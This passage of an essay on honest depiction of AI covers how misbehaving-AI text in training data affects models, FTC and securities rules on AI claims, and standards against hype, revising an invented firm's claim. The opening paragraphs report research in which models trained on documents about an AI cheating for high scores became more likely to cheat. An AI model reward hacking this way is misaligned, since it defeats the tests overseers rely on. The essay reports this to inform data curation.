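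These results come from models picking one of two written answers, and nobody has shown that this predicts what an AI agent with real tools would do. The team lacked the resources to train each model several times, so they don't know how much the scores vary by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than what leading companies use. The good examples didn't protect the models against a separate problem, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in general.

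Anthropic has reported related effects in its own models. In January 2025, its researchers described training a model on invented documents about Claude's supposed habit of cheating to get high scores. The model became more likely to cheat, although further training removed the worst of this behavior. A few months later, in its report on Claude Opus 4, the company said that an early version sometimes repeated details from imaginary scenarios in an earlier experiment about deceptive AI, including the name of a fictitious chicken company. Anthropic had published the transcripts of that experiment, and they had ended up in the training data.

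Some people now write stories specifically for machines to read. Aaron Silverbook and a team called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, which they used in some of their experiments. (*Hyperstition* is a word for a fiction that makes itself real.)

### Should writers avoid treacherous machines?

One more novel about bad AI would add almost nothing to a model's training data. The third model was trained on 5 billion tokens about bad AI in the main stage of its pretraining. At about four tokens to every three words, that is as much text as 37,500 novels of 100,000 words each. A famous villain adds more, because reviewers, fans and journalists write about it for decades, but no author can plan for that.

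The people who choose the training data have far more control. They can add good examples as well as remove bad ones, and adding them seems to work better. Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining. This lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by an average of 2–4 percentage points. A company may not want to accept that loss, but it is small compared with asking every writer in the world to avoid a subject.

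Avoiding depictions of AI misbehaviour would also deprive people of useful warnings, and researchers need descriptions of bad behaviour to test for it, as this team did with *AI 2027*. Even the good examples had to be frank about what could go wrong, and many described an AI that considered the bad option and explained why it refused. A writer who wants to help could tell that sort of story, which is also more interesting than one about a machine that never had the chance to betray anyone.

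Researchers who publish thousands of transcripts in the voice of a scheming AI have more reason to be careful than novelists do. Their files are large and closely resemble the situations a real model will face, and few people would miss them if they were left out of training data. Researchers can put a distinctive string of characters in each file so that developers can find and exclude the files, as people who write AI tests already do. This works only if developers look for the string.

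## Which standards should apply to novelists, forecasters, campaigners and companies

How much care authors owe their readers depends on what they claim, who is likely to act on it, and what happens if it is wrong. In the United States, companies that sell things must already meet a legal minimum.

### What American law demands of companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies that deceive their customers. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is *material*, which means likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was misled, so the legal idea of deception is broader than the philosophical one, in which an attempt to deceive counts only if it succeeds.

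If reasonable people could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. An advertiser that wrote that its AI "cures most cancers" couldn't defend the claim by saying it meant most types of cancer in mice. But a company isn't responsible for every silly misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The test also depends on the audience. If a company markets a cure to dying people, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the advertisement, because dying people may be especially easy to mislead about cures.

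Companies can still boast. The FTC generally allows *puffery*, the legal term for exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. One company tried this defence after calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The FTC accepted that people use the word "miracle" loosely, but found that the phrase made the company's other, grossly exaggerated claims more believable. The FTC can also act against a claim presented as an opinion if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, misrepresents its basis, or words it so that readers reasonably take it for a fact.

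The FTC has used these rules against several sellers of AI. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing put it at 53% on general writing. In *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advised companies not to market a tool as universally effective if they trained it only on academic text. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI could make websites meet accessibility guidelines, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The FTC also accused Air AI of falsely promising substantial earnings to small businesses. It announced a settlement in March 2026 with an $18 million judgment, but the owners will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

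In December 2025 the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews. It decided that the possibility of misuse didn't make the product illegal and that the order held back innovation. But it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, as Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* reports.

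All these companies were selling products. It is harder to say whether the FTC could treat an executive's essay about the future as an advertisement, because American law protects opinions on public affairs much more strongly than advertising. The FTC tried something similar in the 1980s, when it pursued the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds over an advertisement that looked like an editorial about smoking and heart disease. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer AI systems away from correct answers. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal treats AI companies' marketing as evidence that they have promised users the best answers they can give. If the FTC keeps that reasoning, general statements about AI may also come to count as promises.

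The rules on what companies tell investors are more lenient about predictions. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5*, investors can't win damages over a company's forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. They also can't win without proving that the person who made the forecast knew it was false or misleading. The company has no duty to update a forecast later. This protection covers only companies that already report to the American financial regulator, and it excludes statements connected with a first sale of shares to the public. But judges have developed a similar rule that private companies can also use if they don't intend to deceive, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024).

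Investors are suing over AI more often. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) counted seven new cases in 2023, 15 in 2024, and 14 in the first nine months of 2025. Some suits have failed because the court found the statements too vague or too clearly about the future. The consultancy Keystone reports that a judge dismissed a claim that the software company GitLab had overhyped its AI, partly for those reasons and partly because the investors hadn't shown that its statements were false. Tesla won a similar case about its promises of self-driving cars, the Daily Journal reports. Lying about what already exists is riskier. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a ruling by Delaware's top business judge that falsely claiming to have a working AI product to attract investment can be fraud, not just puffery.

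These rules make vague claims safer than specific ones. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* tells defence lawyers that the puffery defence suits statements about AI because they tend to be aspirational, but that it won't protect aspirations with hard numbers attached. A company that writes "AI will transform medicine" therefore runs less legal risk than one that writes "we expect three approved drugs by 2030", although readers can check only the second claim. The law is a reasonable minimum standard but a bad guide to honest forecasting.

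### What scientists ask of one another

The law restricts novelists, forecasters and campaigners even less, provided that they avoid fraud and libel. Research ethics offers a better model for them because it covers people who mislead by accident. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2020), the philosopher Kristen Intemann writes that science communication should be accurate and easy to understand, help people make predictions that matter to them, and build trust. It may also aim to create enthusiasm, because new fields need money and recruits. In her view, communicators engage in hype when they sacrifice the other goals to enthusiasm by exaggerating the benefits or the evidence for them.

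Her main example is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about stem cells for stroke patients. Its headline described researchers as "stunned" by an experiment that had helped a patient walk. The article explained that the trial involved only 18 people and had tested safety, not whether the treatment worked. But it described a 71-year-old in a wheelchair who could walk again, and stressed safety although six of the 18 had serious adverse effects. A reader could easily conclude that the treatment was safe and effective, even though the article contained the information needed to doubt it.

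Intemann calls the opposite error *alarmism*. In 1995 news agencies reported that a common type of blood pressure drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. They left out that the risk was mainly to people with heart disease, and that the studies had tested short-acting versions at high doses. Some frightened patients stopped taking their medicine.

An article can give equal space to risks and benefits and still focus on the wrong risks. Intemann discusses a study of news about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, in which 61% of articles mentioned risks or concerns. Many of those articles concentrated on "designer babies", which she considers less pressing than edits in the wrong part of the genome.

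Some professions have written their own guidance. In 2016 the International Society for Stem Cell Research asked its scientists to describe their work accurately, avoid underplaying risks, and monitor how other people represent it. The last request goes further than American law, which lets a company leave an outdated forecast uncorrected. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%, so that readers and authors mean the same thing by it. It generally gives no probabilities for its scenarios of future emissions, because they explore what would happen under different choices. People have often mistaken the highest of these scenarios for a forecast.

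### Seven standards

These rules, and the ways in which authors have misled readers about AI, suggest seven standards.

- *Label the kind of depiction.* This guards against readers mistaking a plan for a forecast, or a forecast for a description of the present. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, warns public bodies that many companies' claims about what their AI can do are really claims about what it will do.
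- *State the conditions.* This guards against a promise that loses its "if" when other people repeat it, so the condition should be in the same sentence as the promise.
- *Give a probability, or say that there is none.* This guards against false precision, and against hiding behind the word "could".
- *Show who loses.* Readers can't judge a future if they see only the people who do well in it.
- *Disclose a stake.* Money is the most obvious stake, but a campaigner who has spent 20 years predicting disaster also has a reputation to protect.
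- *Apply the same test to hopes and fears.* An author who wants odds and sources for a warning should want them for a promise too.
- *Correct the record.* This guards against authors who replace each failed promise with a new one. Timothy Caulfield describes this happening in genetics, where enthusiasts promised a revolution in gene therapy, then one in genes that predict disease, and then one in personalised medicine.

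Disclosing a financial interest helps less than people tend to assume. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company that discloses its stake therefore still has to provide evidence for its claims.

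Correcting the record is the easiest standard for authors to put off. Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, recall that in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted machines that could do any human work within 20 years. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton has since conceded that he was wrong about the timing, which makes his later forecasts easier to trust.

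The standards don't bind everyone equally:

| | Novelist | Forecaster | Campaigner | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label the kind of depiction | Yes, though "a novel" is usually enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State the conditions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give a probability or say there is none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show who loses | No | If it affects the forecast | Yes, including from the campaign's own proposals | Yes |
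| Disclose a stake | If somebody paid for the message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same test for hopes and fears | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct the record | For facts about the real world | Yes, at regular intervals | Yes | Yes |

Many authors have more than one of these roles. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote fiction to campaign, and Amodei makes forecasts, calls for laws and sells AI. Such authors should follow the stricter standards whenever they want readers to act on what they write.

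### Does a novelist owe readers accuracy?

In experiments, stories shifted readers' beliefs, and labelling them as fiction made little difference. These results give some support to people who think novelists bear some responsibility for accuracy. A novelist who knows this can't assume that the label will keep readers from picking up false beliefs.

Opponents of a duty of accuracy for novelists can answer that novels are full of people who lie, believe silly theories or own impossible machines, and that readers would lose a great deal if authors had to leave them out. Nobody can be accurate about 2060 anyway. Such a duty would probably discourage careful writers more than careless ones.

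Michael Crichton's thriller *State of Fear* (2004) suggests where the standards for fiction should stop applying. Its villains are environmentalists who stage natural disasters to frighten people about climate change, and Crichton was entitled to invent them. But he also included footnotes, graphs and an essay giving his own doubts about the science, and in 2005 a Senate committee invited him to testify. The footnotes, graphs and essay made claims about the real world, so he owed readers the same accuracy there as an author of non-fiction.

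Novelists who add no footnotes have less of a duty to be accurate than those who do, but they should still check claims that could hurt somebody. A reader who comes to believe that exercise weakens the heart might stop exercising. A mistaken belief that a robot could run on moonlight matters much less.

### Should sellers have to prove more than campaigners?

People who distrust companies would hold them to a stricter standard, because a seller profits from optimism and can keep failed tests secret. The FTC is also slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers want customers to come back. That reason for leniency doesn't apply to a promise about 2035, which nobody can judge before paying.

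But campaigners gain from exaggeration too. Nerlich (2012) discusses a system of rewards in which journalists are more likely to cover alarming studies, and donors may also favor alarming claims. Like the motives of AI companies, this incentive doesn't show that their warnings are false.

Intemann offers a better way to set the bar, which is to ask what would happen if the claim were wrong. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain of G if it is true and a loss of L if it is false. If p is the probability that it is true, acting is worthwhile when

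p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L/(G + L)

In the late 1990s the biologist Patricia Hunt warned about BPA, a chemical in plastic baby bottles, mainly on evidence that it damaged mouse eggs. If parents who change bottles gain 19 when the warning is right and lose 1 when it is wrong, changing is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. In 2020 several presidents promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 because of studies with fewer than 40 patients each. If a patient who takes such a drug gains 1 when it works and loses 3 when it doesn't, because of side effects or because he has avoided trials of something better, taking it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of working. These numbers are invented, but promoting the drug does seem to require stronger evidence than warning about the bottles.

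The formula has no term for who is speaking or whether the claim is hopeful. A warning that makes heart patients stop taking their medicine needs strong evidence, while a hopeful claim that persuades a charity to fund a small trial needs much less. Similarly, a campaigner who wants AI companies to admit inspectors needs less evidence than one who wants a permanent ban, because a mistaken ban might deprive people of the cures.

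Sellers and campaigners should meet the same standard when they ask people to take the same risk. Sellers have one extra duty, which is to publish the evidence about their own products, because nobody else has that evidence.

### Is it fair to stir emotion with a true claim?

A calm description of a terrible event can also mislead. Someone who feels nothing about a catastrophe has probably not understood it, and a wonderful cure ought to make people happy. Intemann counts enthusiasm as a proper goal, and the journalist Gemma Milne wants researchers to learn "a more responsible form of hype" so that people will listen to them. Duarte (2024) accepts in *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype*, based on her own time in technology start-ups, that new ventures need excitement.

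The objection is that emotion can take the place of evidence. Absorbed readers are less critical, so moving them makes it harder for them to check what they are reading. The patient who got out of the wheelchair really could walk, but with 18 patients and no comparison group, nobody could tell whether the stem cells were the reason.

It is fair for an author to make readers feel how good or bad an outcome would be, but not to use that feeling to persuade them that it is likely. One way to check is to ask whether readers would still feel the same after learning the facts the work leaves out. *Threads* passes this test, since viewers who look up the effects of nuclear weapons will be no less frightened of them. The stem cell story probably fails, because a reader who learns about the adverse effects will feel less hopeful.

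### Can caveats cure a misleading whole?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges an advertisement by its *net impression*. Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because many people read only the headline, and a routine disclaimer may not correct a deceptive message.

Securities law applies a different standard to company forecasts. Congress wanted companies to publish forecasts without fearing a lawsuit whenever one failed. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, its 1995 report on the bill said that courts should examine the cautions accompanying a forecast, not the speaker's state of mind. Horwich's *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* argues that adequate cautions are therefore a complete defence, even for a company that knew its projection was false. That may be a sensible rule for deciding who can sue, but it can't be a standard of honesty,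 because a forecaster who doesn't believe his own forecast is lying, however many risks he lists.

Some of this difference comes from the audience. Professional investors expect to read the cautions, while someone scrolling past an advertisement doesn't. But *AI 2027* had attentive readers, and its footnote about later median forecasts didn't prevent misunderstandings.

A caveat can also mislead if it presents a known problem as a mere possibility. *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Secretariat, 2026) describes several lawsuits that accuse companies of warning that problems with AI might happen when they already had. These are only allegations, but a company whose system made 400 errors last month would mislead readers by saying only that the system "may make errors".

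A caveat works if it changes what readers think the author said. An author can test this by asking ten people to summarise the piece. If eight of them leave the caveat out, she should move it to the headline or weaken the claim.

### One paragraph, revised seven times

Suppose that an invented company, Pellworth AI, publishes this paragraph:

> Within ten years, our AI will end cancer and bring abundance to every family on Earth. Every day of delay costs thousands of lives. Join us.

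Nobody has tested the paragraph on readers, so what each change costs in persuasive force is a guess.

Pellworth has to label its claim about ending cancer as a goal or a forecast. It admits that the claim is a goal, so it changes "will" to "we want to". This makes the claim much weaker, because any company can want to end cancer.

The conditions are that AI becomes much better at biology and stays under human control, clinical trials succeed, and governments share the gains. Stating them hurts Pellworth less than it seems, since investors and doctors would have thought of most of them. But Pellworth can no longer take credit for abundance, which depends more on governments than on its product.

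The company's scientists think there is a one in five chance that their AI will lead to a drug that halves deaths from lung cancer by 2036. They have no estimate for abundance. Going from a certain end to cancer to a 20% chance of halving deaths from one type weakens the claim more than any other change. Still, lung cancer kills about 1.8 million people a year, so halving those deaths would save about 900,000 lives a year. A one in five chance of doing so would save about 180,000 lives a year on average, which is more than most companies can claim.

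Pellworth's AI will probably replace some of its customers' staff. If Pellworth says so, it will lose support among workers and politicians, though it may attract a few employers.

*The stake.* The company sells the AI and is raising money. This costs almost nothing because readers already assume it.

The same test should apply to hopes and fears. The sentence about delay is a warning, and it gives no odds or sources. If the AI has a one in five chance of working, delay has at most a one in five chance of causing those deaths. Haste could also cause deaths. An honest version would lose the urgency that Pellworth's fundraisers probably liked most about the original.

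In 2024 the company promised to have a drug on sale by 2026, but its drug is still in an early safety trial. Admitting this is embarrassing once, but it also gives readers a reason to believe the company's new estimate. A rival that hides its failures can't give them that reason.

The paragraph now reads:

> Our goal is for our AI to help end cancer. We forecast a one in five chance that by 2036 it will have led to a drug that halves deaths from lung cancer. In making that forecast, we allowed for the possibility that AI doesn't get much better at biology, that people lose control of it, or that the trials fail. We can't say whether AI will make everyone rich, because that depends on governments more than on us. Some people will probably lose their jobs because of it. Both delay and haste could lead to deaths. We sell this AI and are raising money. In 2024 we promised to have a drug on sale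 by 2026, and we have one in an early safety trial. We will report on this forecast every January.

This version is about five times as long as the original, which is a drawback. Pellworth could put a single sentence on a poster, "We think there is a one in five chance that our AI will help halve lung cancer deaths by 2036", and print the rest underneath. The sentence can leave out the conditions because the probability already allows for them.

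However, the honest version gives Pellworth's investors a number and a date to sue over, while the original was mostly puffery. A rival that keeps writing "will" may also raise money faster. Pellworth would therefore find the standards much easier to follow if its competitors adopted them at the same time.
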